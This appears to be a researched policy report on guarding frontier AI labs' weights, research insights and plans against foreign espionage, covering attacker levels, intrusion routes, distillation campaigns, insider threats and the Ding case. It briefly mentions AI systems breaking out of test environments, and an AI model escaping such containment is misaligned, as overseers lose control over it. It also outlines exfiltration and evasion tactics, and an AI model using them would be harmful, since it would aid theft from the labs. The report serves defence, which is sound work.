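# Protecting frontier AI research from foreign intelligence theft: security standards, insider risk and the disclosure of breaches

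## What foreign intelligence services could steal from an AI lab

Frontier developers, or labs, are companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. They use computing power (compute), data and algorithms to produce a trained model, which is a set of files that anyone with suitable chips can run. These files cost a great deal to make but very little to copy. Foreign governments have commercial, military and intelligence reasons to want both the files and the know-how behind them. The labs have begun to respond. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays Financial Times reporting that OpenAI has hired from the CIA, and that Anthropic has recruited from the US intelligence community for jobs that involve watching its own staff.

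Much of the subject's vocabulary comes from RAND, a nonprofit US research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) covers the theft of trained models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), also from RAND, extends that work to research methods.

### The assets

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Copies are stored on data-centre servers wherever the company trains the model, experiments on it or runs it for customers, and sometimes on a customer's own premises. A frontier model's weights take up terabytes. RAND considers this size an advantage for defenders because large transfers are easier to notice. Sending one terabyte over a steady connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 22 hours.

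A thief who copies a model's weights avoids the cost of producing them, which was reportedly $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both leading models of 2023. RAND found that the thief would then need only the compute to run the model and its architecture, meaning the structure the weights fit into. RAND estimated in 2024 that the compute would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), and a thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves. The developer cannot monitor the users of a stolen copy or close their accounts. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, points out that many of the model's safeguards are in the weights, so someone who holds the file can try to train them away.

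Algorithmic insights are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper to build. Some concern training, such as a new architecture or a better way of cleaning data. Others improve a model after its main training or make it run faster in use. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, the same training recipe may exist as code, as an internal document, as a slide shown to executives and as something five researchers know. An insight can be a tuning trick that fits into a couple of sentences or a complete training pipeline that runs to tens of thousands of lines of code, and its value does not seem to rise with its size. The attention mechanism of the transformer, the architecture that underlies modern language models, is so compact that experts at RAND's workshop thought an idea like it could leak through an overheard phone call.

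Source code implements many of a lab's insights. It sits in shared repositories and on developers' machines, and it is much smaller than model weights. According to Value the Markets' *Breaches Raise Questions Over AI Security at Anthropic, OpenAI*, Anthropic once accidentally exposed nearly 2,000 source files, with more than 500,000 lines, for about three hours. That much code is perhaps 20 or 30 megabytes, which anyone can download in seconds. Stealing it saves a thief the months of engineering needed to make a known method run reliably on thousands of chips. Code can also reveal weaknesses that an attacker could later use to steal the weights.

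Training data is bulky (GPT-4's was rumoured to exceed 10 terabytes) but less exclusive. Developers scrape much of it from public sources or buy it from commercial suppliers, so part of it is outside their control from the start, and a rival can often collect something similar. The valuable parts are the selection, the cleaning and the material that experts write to order. Suppliers of that material are also targets. techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026), a thin source that relays Bloomberg, reports that outsiders used information from a breach at the data supplier Mercor to help guess the online location of Mythos, an Anthropic model then open only to selected companies.

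The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit group that drafts security standards with lab staff, believes a model's inputs and outputs also need protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), the group's first draft, lists both among a lab's critical assets because an attacker can use inputs to plant hidden flaws and outputs for distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to give it some of the same abilities.

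Business and strategic plans take up very little storage and are spread across board papers, chat channels and conversations. ITPro's *Hackers stole OpenAI product secrets in 2023 data breach* reports that the intruder who entered OpenAI's systems in 2023 reached an online forum where staff discussed the company's products and technologies. Constantin's article also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room. Plans would not directly help a foreign service build a model, but they would reveal which research directions the lab believes in, when it expects results, what chips it has ordered, and which employees know the most and would therefore be useful to recruit.

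AI labs have recently begun to hold another kind of secret: discoveries made by their models. On 2 December 2026 the US National Security Agency (NSA) warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies threaten cryptographic systems. A few pages of mathematics describing such a discovery could be worth more to an intelligence service than any model. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, writes that an adversary that stole the findings could in theory unlock large amounts of sensitive Western data, including encrypted traffic it has already collected and stored.

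### Weights compared with insights

A thief who steals a model's weights can immediately run the model, adapt it and profit from it without doing any research. A stolen research insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, though it does not provide a model by itself. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that some insights are more strategically valuable than any single model because they give the thief the ability to build frontier AI, rather than only use one existing model.

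Their example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and further training pushes the model towards the kind they prefer. This method did much to turn raw text predictors into usable assistants. If a rival had obtained the core technique before its inventors published it, the rival would have had nothing to deploy that day. But it could have made any large language model it was able to train far more usable, and the advantage would have carried over into each later generation.

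A stolen training recipe is of little use to a thief without the compute, data and engineers to follow it, although the thief could still sell it to someone better equipped. RAND's researchers cite the V3 and R1 models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek as evidence that clever algorithms can offset a shortage of hardware. However, the $5.6 million of compute that DeepSeek reported for V3's final training run left out earlier research and experiments, and outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. A lack of resources is less of a barrier to using techniques that are applied after the main training. These often cost little, and a small team could use them on a model that anyone may download.

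Stolen research insights can reduce the compute a thief needs to build a capable model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance in language models halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a gain of nearly threefold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year, or a halving roughly every four and a half months. A thief who obtained a full year of the field's improvements, and could apply them all, would need about a third of the compute on the older estimate and a sixth on the more recent one. These are upper bounds on the savings, because no real theft would be so complete and some of the improvements become public anyway.

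The distinction between model weights and research insights may also be weakening. Thiergart and colleagues wrote their draft chiefly for a lab that is approaching fully automated AI research, where a model's main economic value comes from the research it does inside the company. A thief who stole that model's weights would get both a usable model and a source of new insights, but would still need compute, and probably more of it.

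### Attackers, from amateurs to states

An outsider is an attacker who starts without authorised access. An insider is anyone with authorised access, including staff, contractors and suppliers, who misuses it or is used by others. RAND grades both kinds of operation on one scale of operational capacity, from OC1 to OC5, based on the operation's people, time, money and starting position.

| Level | People and time | Budget | Starting position | Typical operations |
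|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1, amateur attempts | One person with some security expertise, several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure, no access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks |
| OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One broadly capable person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Own hacking infrastructure, no access | Individual professionals; skilled groups on low-priority targets |
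| OC3, cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, several months; or an insider with far fewer resources | Up to $1 million | Major infrastructure without access; or an insider's access | Criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| OC4, standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, power to intercept communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies |
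| OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The handful of operations that the strongest states rank highest |

The scale grades individual operations, so one country can mount attacks at several levels. RAND estimated that each of the top cyber powers can mount more than 100 OC4 operations a year, whereas governments reserve OC5 operations for the few targets they want most. A lab's risk therefore depends partly on how much a foreign government wants what it has, which the lab cannot know. Thiergart and colleagues assume the worst and take as their main threat an OC5 operation, in which about 1,000 experts work for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. They expect states to have strong incentives to acquire models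 that can automate AI research, or to stop rivals from getting them.

The third level groups criminal syndicates with disgruntled researchers, who have neither the money nor the hacking skill of a syndicate. RAND acknowledges that this is an odd mixture, but puts them together because a robust defence against either takes a comparable investment, even though the measures only partly overlap.

### What is publicly known about theft

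There was no confirmed public case of model weight theft as of December 2025, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which experts wrote with guidance from nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. There was still none in early December 2026. Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, and Faisal both relay a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Anthropic would struggle to withstand state hackers, which Anthropic disputes. Faisal describes the loss of weights as a risk rather than something that has happened.

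RAND nevertheless counted at least one irreversible leak of a model that ranked among the best of its day, Meta's language model in 2023, and arguably a second, from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both companies had given copies to outside users before the files spread, so the leaks came from recipients rather than break-ins. The outsiders who gained access to Anthropic's Mythos used the model, but no one has reported that they copied it. Prosecutors have also pursued the theft of other AI secrets, as in the case against the former Google engineer Linwei Ding.

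The best-documented copying by foreign companies has been distillation, in which a company queries another developer's model and trains its own on the answers. In a September 2026 advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) accused six Chinese firms of extracting billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's awareness. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. This may be mild evidence against weight theft, because a firm that already had a model's weights would have less reason to collect its answers. But an intelligence service might hold stolen weights and never pass them to a commercial developer.

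The lack of a confirmed case should provide little comfort, because existing detection is not good enough to rule out theft.

Theft by copying is hard to notice because the owner still has the original, and a state that succeeds benefits from keeping quiet. RAND reported that most intrusions by advanced, persistent attackers last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Estimates based on detected cases will therefore understate theft, especially by the strongest attackers.

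Victims can also keep breaches from the public. OpenAI told its staff and board about the 2023 intrusion but not the public. The San Francisco broadcaster KQED made a similar point in July 2026 about AI systems that break out of their test environments. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed such incidents by then, no rule in force required developers to tell the public, and other developers' silence did not show that they had had none.

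The lack of public reports of stolen weights is only weak evidence that no theft has happened. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 30% chance that a state has already stolen a frontier model's weights, and a 20% chance that such a theft would be public by now. The lack of reports is then certain if there was no theft and 80% likely if there was, so the observer's estimate should fall only to 0.3 × 0.8 / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7), or about 26%. It would fall much further if thefts usually became public, as they would if thieves posted the files online, which is how the Meta leak became known. An intelligence service that runs a stolen model privately gives no such sign. Stolen insights are even harder to trace, because a rival that adopts a stolen technique looks much like one that discovered it independently.

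## How outsiders take models and research

Outsiders can reach a lab's secrets by many routes, few of them specific to AI. RAND listed 38 routes to model weights, in nine categories, and its later work on algorithmic insights lists 44. RAND included a route in the list of 38 if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the route new but likely, or if several experts vouched for cases that remain secret. Attackers have used the vast majority of these routes, mostly against organisations outside AI.

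### The nine categories

| Category (number of routes) | What it exploits | Who can use it | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code (4) | Flaws in software | Amateurs, if the software is out of date; states, if the attack needs a stock of secret flaws | Fast updates, less exposed software, several layers of protection |
| Compromising existing credentials (4) | Passwords and keys that belong to real users | Amateurs upwards | Physical security keys, narrow permissions |
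| Undermining the access control system (4) | Weak or sabotaged encryption, login and permission systems | A few states for the encryption itself; more attackers for bugs in the software around it | Independent layers, checks built into hardware |
| Bypassing the primary security system (3) | Wrong settings, forgotten copies, neglected login methods | Anyone patient enough to search | Tracking of every copy, automatic checks of settings |
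| AI-specific routes (5) | Immature machine learning software; answers that reveal the model | Uncertain, but some skill in machine learning helps | Very little code near the weights, limits on queries |
| Nontrivial access to data or networks (3) | Removable drives, stray electronic signals, conversations | Mainly states, though costs are falling | Isolated networks, no personal devices near the weights |
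| Unauthorised physical access (7) | Offices, data centres, homes, hotel rooms | Petty thieves at one end, armies at the other | Guards, searches for planted devices, disk encryption |
| Supply chain attacks (3) | Suppliers' equipment, code and access | Criminals and states | Reviews of suppliers, an inventory of all software |
| Human intelligence (5) | People with access | Anyone able to bribe, threaten or plant someone | Vetting, monitoring, a programme against insider threats |

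Software flaws are open to the widest range of attackers. An amateur can use off-the-shelf tools to look for known flaws in software that its owner has not updated. A zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, is harder to obtain. Brokers sell single zero-days for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, and an earlier RAND study found that the median one stays hidden from outsiders for five years. Capable states may hold dozens. RAND considers this a different kind of threat, because an attacker with 50 unknown flaws can get through several layers of defence, including the monitoring software, while an attacker with two may well fail. Market prices are a poor guide to what a state will spend on a given target, because an exploit costs very little to reuse once an intelligence service has paid for it.

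Stealing credentials takes even fewer resources. Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung this way. One-time login codes give only limited protection, because an attacker who can trick someone into revealing a password can often get the code too. Physical security keys protect against this much better.

Attackers can sometimes take data without breaking through any defences. In 2023 Microsoft accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of internal data, probably more than the size of a frontier model's weights, because one access token granted more access than it should have. Stray copies of weights left over from training runs and experiments are a particular problem for AI labs, because the security team may not know they exist.

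Disconnecting the weights from the internet helps, but isolated networks are often less isolated than their owners think. One expert told RAND that classified networks of this kind unintentionally communicated with the internet about 300 times a year. The security company ESET counted 17 malware families that used USB devices to breach isolated networks over 15 years, and suspected state involvement in all of them.

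The most extreme physical route is a military takeover. During the 2021 coup in Myanmar, soldiers broke into data centres across the country and held employees at gunpoint if they resisted. A lab can do little about that alone and would depend on its own government for protection.

RAND concluded from this variety of methods that a thief needs only one to work, so heavy spending on software security does not make up for an unguarded server room or a bribed engineer.

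### How RAND judged feasibility

RAND scored the feasibility of every route from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of its five attacker levels. The score is a rough likelihood that a single operation at that level could carry out the attack against an average technology company with only basic security. An attack counts as successful if it brings the thief closer to the weights, so a high score does not mean that the route delivers the whole model. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weakest levels, which go up to criminal syndicates and insiders, but higher for one or both state levels, so a company that plans only for criminals could overlook all eight.

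The scores rest on expert opinion. RAND interviewed 32 people from government, the security industry and AI companies, showed them draft scores and brought experts together in workshops. Most of them commented on fewer than half of the routes. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the published figures are what RAND calls a conceptual "center of mass" rather than true averages. RAND set aside an expert's view only where known cases contradicted it.

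The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking and weaker attackers. They disagreed about the strongest states, especially about side-channel attacks (which infer secrets from things like a machine's power use or noise) and how many zero-days a state can obtain. The scores are therefore least reliable for the attackers that matter most here. RAND thought its assessments could well understate the threat, since capable attackers probably have methods unknown to outside experts.

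In 2024, RAND expected only a few capable states to be able to attack the foundations of encryption. In December 2026, the NSA warned about undisclosed cryptographic discoveries. If the methods leaked, others could carry out such attacks too.

### From first foothold to exfiltration

Most real operations combine several routes. An attack on a lab might plausibly begin with an engineer's home computer, as the breach of the password manager LastPass did. The attackers exploited a flaw in media software on an employee's own machine, which an update released more than two years earlier would have fixed, and then recorded the employee's password as it was typed. A lab can block this step by letting staff reach internal systems only from devices that the company manages and keeps up to date. Requiring a physical security key would also prevent an attacker from logging in with the password alone.

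Once intruders have a working login, they need to learn where the lab keeps the weights, which accounts can reach them and which machines lie in between. Narrow permissions limit how much an intruder can see from one engineer's account. Automated monitoring may flag an account that connects at odd hours or opens systems it has never used. Labs can also plant decoys, such as a fake store of credentials, which no employee has any reason to touch. This stage is probably the defenders' best opportunity to detect an intruder, because exploration takes time and produces a lot of unusual activity.

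An intruder who wants research needs access only to the systems that many employees use every day, which hold design documents, source code and staff discussions. The person who broke into OpenAI in 2023 got no further than a staff forum. The files are also small enough to copy out without attracting attention.

Stealing the weights takes another step, because in a well-run lab very few accounts can read them directly. Researchers work with the model through an interface that lets them run or adjust it but not copy it. The intruder would have to take over one of those few accounts, find a flaw in the interface or discover a forgotten copy elsewhere. Requiring a second person to approve sensitive actions would stop an intruder who controls only one account. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others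 thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

Finally, the intruder has to get the file out. A sudden transfer of terabytes should set off an alarm, but a patient thief could spread two terabytes over 30 days, which averages only about 6 megabits per second, roughly what one high-definition video stream uses. Alarms that look for spikes would miss this, which is one reason for hard limits on what can leave the system. The intruder may also try to erase the logs, so RAND recommends protecting them in hardware against state attackers.

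Even good defences at each stage can fail against repeated attempts. If defenders had an independent 50% chance of catching an intruder at each of the four stages, one operation in 16 would succeed, and a state that ran 20 operations would have about a 72% chance of succeeding at least once. The lab's real odds could be better, because a failed attempt may alert it to the next one, or worse, because an intruder with one stolen administrator's account may get past several protections at once.

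### Suppliers and cloud hosts

Labs buy chips, servers and security tools, build on open-source code written by strangers, and hire contractors to produce training data. Each of these can give an attacker a way in that the lab does not control. RAND distinguishes the equipment and services a lab uses, the outside code it builds into its software, and the vendors that hold its information. Attackers can also get in through a supplier's suppliers. In 2022 the hacking group Lapsus$ entered Okta, which manages logins for other businesses, through one of Okta's vendors. RAND reports that this gave the group access to 366 companies.

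Machine learning software adds to the problem because it changes quickly and depends on a lot of other code. Attackers once slipped a malicious component into a prerelease version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building models, and it collected sensitive data from machines that installed that version. Even a lab with excellent security could have installed it.

Cloud hosts provide guarded data centres and modern security tools that a young company would struggle to match, and RAND's most basic level of defence relies on them. But one failure at the host can affect many customers. Attackers who obtained a Microsoft signing key used it to forge logins and enter the accounts of dozens of organisations.

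In the AI industry, the 2026 breach at Mercor reportedly helped outsiders locate Anthropic's Mythos, even though Mercor did not host Anthropic's models. State hackers also work on a much larger scale. In August 2025 CISA, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, and its partners warned of a Chinese state-sponsored compromise that they called a global threat, and urged all organisations to hunt for signs of it. The warning did not single out AI labs, but a lab that finds nothing on its own network still has to trust that its suppliers have looked as carefully.

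### Distillation and the September 2026 advisory

Outsiders can distil a model without breaking in, because they need only access to its answers. Developers routinely distil their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the US government objects to companies distilling a competitor's model on a large scale against the competitor's terms of use.

In a September 2026 advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI named six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The companies allegedly took billions of tokens from millions of exchanges with versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. According to the agencies, Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model, and Z.AI took billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. MiniMax allegedly tried to trick Anthropic's coding tool into treating itself as a MiniMax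 product.

Anthropic and OpenAI do not offer their models in China, so the companies allegedly reached them indirectly. They sent requests through cloud providers and through resellers that combine many developers' models and strip out user information. They also used a grey market of proxy services known as "transfer stations", and bought premium subscriptions in bulk for teams of developers to share. When a provider blocked one path, their software switched to another. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) adds that MiniMax reportedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

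The developers had made similar accusations earlier. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, Moonshot alone ran more than 3.4 million exchanges through hundreds of fraudulent accounts, and the company traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers. The legal publication Lawfare gives Anthropic's total for the Chinese labs it caught as 16 million exchanges over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy legitimate customer could easily exceed, so a limit on each account would do little. Bans did not help much either, because new accounts replaced banned ones within hours, according to the law and policy publication Just Security.

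The agencies say the distillation takes place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying Beijing ordered it. SecureWorld notes that the agencies offered no direct evidence of state direction, and CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models* describes Beijing as tacitly encouraging the practice but not directing it.

Beijing rejected the accusations. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reported that the foreign ministry urged the United States to refrain from "unfounded accusations or smears", and that DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to questions. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quoted the commerce ministry's spokesperson as calling the claims groundless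 and distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

Moonshot had already answered a similar charge in July. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, had accused the company of distilling Fable 5 to build K3, as Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*. A Moonshot employee replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that building a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record, according to 华尔街见闻's Chinese news item *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. 李 (2026), in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*, reported that Huang Zhenxin, Moonshot's head of enterprise business, formally denied the charge and credited K3's gains to original architecture. The same article reported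 that Dean Ball of OpenAI, a critic of K3, conceded that distillation could not account for its performance. Outside researchers also complained of a lack of evidence, according to Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*.

The employee's dates do not rule out distillation. Two weeks is far too short to train a large model from nothing, but it may be long enough to improve a nearly finished one with another model's answers. Ball's concession carries more weight because it came from a competitor. The agencies' advisory lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025, although both came out after that period. Many of the other models on the list are newer than the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025, so they could have contributed only to later versions. These errors do not disprove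 the campaigns, which Anthropic's account records independently supported, but they are a reason for caution about the claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy. The agencies published no underlying data for that claim.

The agencies recommended that developers watch for suspicious accounts, such as new ones that immediately use their maximum allowance, and share what they find with cloud providers and resellers, since no single company sees a whole campaign. They also recommended subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. Hsiao (2026), in *US security agencies tell AI firms to degrade answers*, called this the most operationally striking recommendation, because the developer would not tell the user. According to SecureWorld, the alterations could include shallower reasoning or a different but still correct line of argument, and the agencies wanted developers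 to inform safety researchers and outside evaluators of any changes. Distillers are hard to tell from large legitimate customers, and a developer that mistakes a customer for a distiller would secretly give worse answers to someone who is paying for good ones.

Altering the answers may not work very well either. Jiang (2026) tested nine versions of such defences in the DistillGuard study, and most barely harmed the model trained on the answers. Withholding the original model's step-by-step reasoning had a clearer effect, at least in mathematics, where it reduced the copying model's score to 31.4%. Hidden reasoning can still leak, however. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, October 2026) reported that the security company Xint had found a flaw in OpenAI's systems that let researchers move reasoning from one model to another, which could make distillation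 cheaper.

### Distillation compared with espionage

Advocates of a tougher response treat distillation as theft. *AI Distillation Attacks*, a paper from the US think tank IAPS, calls it intellectual property theft at scale and argues for government action regardless of how well distillation currently works. The economic complaint is reasonable, because a developer spends heavily to find out how to make a model reason or write code well, and a competitor can then collect good examples of the model's output for the price of a subscription.

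The answers can teach a competitor's model behaviour such as a style, a skill or a way of working through problems, particularly if they include the reasoning. The competitor still needs a capable base model and its own computing power. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, explains that the result depends partly on how many answers the competitor obtains and how much compute it has. The quantities are small beside ordinary training data. In defending K3, Huang spoke of training on 20 trillion tokens; 10 billion tokens of Claude's answers would be one two-thousandth of that. This is too little to build a model from scratch, but a few billion well-chosen tokens could matter a great deal in the final stages of training.

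Distillation does not give the copier the original weights, the code, the training recipe or the company's plans. It also cannot copy a model that the developer has not yet made available, which is what a foreign intelligence service might want most. According to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), Kratsios argued that the abilities of distilled models may not hold up as developers get better at blocking distillation. Just Security notes that safeguards do not necessarily carry over to the copy. The public could therefore face some of the same misuse risks as after a theft of weights.

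Model extraction, a related technique, comes closer to theft of the weights themselves, because the attacker tries to work out the numbers inside a model from its answers. Researchers with ordinary paid access have used it to recover one layer from each of several OpenAI models. RAND's experts disagreed about how feasible it would be to extract a whole frontier model, with views ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

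In the United States, breaking into a company's computer to take data is a federal crime under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Someone distilling a model, by contrast, usually has an account that the developer granted. The developer's clearest claim is therefore a civil one, for breach of the terms of use, and an American company would struggle to enforce a judgment in China. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), so a prosecution based only on the terms of use is unlikely to succeed. Prosecutors would have a stronger case if the distiller had used a false identity or tried to evade a ban.

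Trade secret law has a similar gap. The federal statute does not count reverse engineering as an improper way to learn a secret, so a developer would probably have to show that the distiller gained access by deception. Copyright is unlikely to help, since US law requires a human author and a model's answers may have none. A copyright claim would also be awkward for the labs, because artists, authors and media organisations are suing AI companies for training on their work without permission, as CyberScoop notes.

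Economic espionage is even harder to prove. Prosecutors must show that someone took a trade secret intending or knowing that the theft would benefit a foreign government or an entity it controls. The agencies' phrase about "awareness" refers to what Beijing knew about the companies, which would not by itself prove what the companies intended.

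## How insiders take secrets, and how they differ from outsiders

Many of a lab's staff work every day with its source code and plans, which distillers never see. Contractors and suppliers' engineers may have similar access. Some of these people steal secrets deliberately, while others give them away without noticing.

### Five kinds of insider

A self-starter steals for personal gain without anyone's instructions. The motive is usually commercial, such as founding a company or getting a better job at a competitor. A buyer or investor may appear only after the theft, so a foreign government can benefit from a theft it did not order. In such a case, its intelligence service had no contact with the thief and so left no trace of any.

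A recruit takes secrets because someone else asked. The recruiter may offer money or a prestigious job, or appeal to the person's loyalty to a country. In a well-documented case at Twitter, the U.S. Department of Justice alleged that Saudi officials and a Saudi intermediary persuaded two employees, Ahmad Abouammo and Ali Alzabarah, to use their staff credentials to obtain private information about users, including dissidents and critics of the Saudi government. According to the department's case page, *United States v. Ahmad Abouammo*, prosecutors charged both men in 2019 with acting as unregistered Saudi agents, and accused Abouammo of giving the FBI false documents about payments from a Saudi official. A jury convicted Abouammo in August 2022. Alzabarah had flown to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, the day after Twitter confronted him, and never stood trial. Neither man was a senior executive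 or needed users' private data for his job. A recruiter targeting an AI lab might likewise prefer an engineer with overly broad permissions to a famous researcher.

A foreign service might coerce an employee by threatening relatives who still live in its country, or by threatening to reveal a debt or an affair. A willing recruit can also become a coerced one, because after the first payment the recruiter can threaten to expose it. Long prison sentences do little to deter coerced employees, who may already fear something worse. They are more likely to come forward if the lab has promised to help staff who report an approach.

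An applicant who uses a false identity is already working for someone else when the lab hires them. Anthropic raised this risk in the October 2026 filing for its share offering. In July 2024, KnowBe4, an American security training company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean as a software engineer. The applicant had used a stolen American identity and passed four video interviews and a background check. The new employee's laptop began loading malware as soon as it arrived. KnowBe4 caught this quickly and reported no loss of data. A more patient impostor would do the job well for a year or two and wait for wider access.

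Careless talkers reveal secrets without meaning to. They may describe an unpublished result at a party or show a confidential slide at a conference. A skilled questioner can also draw information out of them, for example by saying something slightly wrong about a training method and waiting for them to correct it. Intelligence services call this elicitation. The employee may never realise it happened, so there may be nobody to report it and no crime to investigate.

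People can move between these groups, and some insiders have already left the lab. A researcher who changes jobs takes years of know-how with them, and California, where many frontier developers are based, generally does not enforce agreements not to join a competitor. Copying files when leaving is illegal, but a lab has much less legal control over the general skills and experience its former staff use elsewhere.

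### Linwei Ding and Google

Linwei Ding, a Chinese national also known as Leon Ding, joined Google as a software engineer in May 2019. According to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026), prosecutors said he began stealing confidential information three years later, when an early-stage Chinese technology company was courting him. The information described the hardware and software that let Google's data centres train large AI models. Some of it concerned chips that Google designs to gain an advantage over other cloud companies and to rely less on Nvidia.

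According to the indictment, Ding copied the contents of the original files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those to a personal Google Cloud account. Software that tracks the movement of sensitive documents could easily miss this, because the PDFs were new files with no obvious link to the originals. The upload probably did not look very suspicious either, because it went from a Google network to Google's own cloud service.

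Sources count the stolen material differently. Prosecutors counted more than 500 files in the first indictment, in March 2024, and more than 1,000 in a second in February 2025. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026), drawing on trial evidence, gives over 2,000 pages between May 2022 and April 2023, and Reuters refers to thousands of pages. These figures are compatible, since one file can contain many pages. A thousand files over about a year is roughly three a day, which would not stand out in a busy engineer's work.

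Google missed these uploads for about a year and a half after they began. In early December 2023, its security staff did notice that Ding had sent more files to a second personal account. Prosecutors say he told an investigator that he wanted evidence of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted the files. He did not mention the earlier uploads. China Money Network reports that he downloaded the stolen secrets to his own computer less than two weeks before he resigned.

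While still employed at Google, Ding also negotiated to become chief technology officer of one Chinese start-up and then founded another, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, where he was chief executive. He told potential investors that he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. While he was in China, a colleague scanned his badge at a Google building so that he appeared to be at work there. Google searched his past network activity and found the earlier uploads only after it learned that he had presented his company at an investor event in Beijing, a public appearance that software on his laptop would not have recorded.

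Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of theft of trade secrets, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's 2024 announcement, *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*. The second indictment divided the material into seven categories and charged him with both theft of trade secrets and economic espionage for each. In January 2026 a jury convicted him on all 14 counts after an 11-day trial.

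On 20 August Judge Vince Chhabria acquitted Ding on the seven espionage counts and upheld his convictions on the seven theft counts. He ruled that there was too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit the Chinese government. Prosecutors had pointed out that Ding stressed China's national AI policies to investors. He had also applied to a talent programme sponsored by Shanghai's city government, saying he planned to help China achieve internationally competitive computing power. This shows that he wanted official support, but a founder seeking money has every reason to write such things whether or not he means them. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the ruling's description of the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which does not sound like an operation run by a professional intelligence service.

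The acquittal reduced the possible penalty, because each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, compared with up to 10 years and $250,000 for each count of theft. The court scheduled sentencing for 1 September. By October Ding was appealing against his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

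The US government then used a law with a lower threshold, the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act, which took effect in January 2023. It requires sanctions on foreign persons that engage in or benefit from significant theft of US trade secrets, and the government did not have to show that Beijing was the intended beneficiary. On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Shanghai Zhisuan and four entities connected with MiraclePlus, a Beijing firm that invests in start-ups and runs programmes for founders. The four were its management company, two of its venture funds and a business that one of the funds owns. According to China Money Network, the sanctions forbid Americans to invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or bonds. That could hurt a venture firm that wants American money, but would matter less to one that raises its funds in China.

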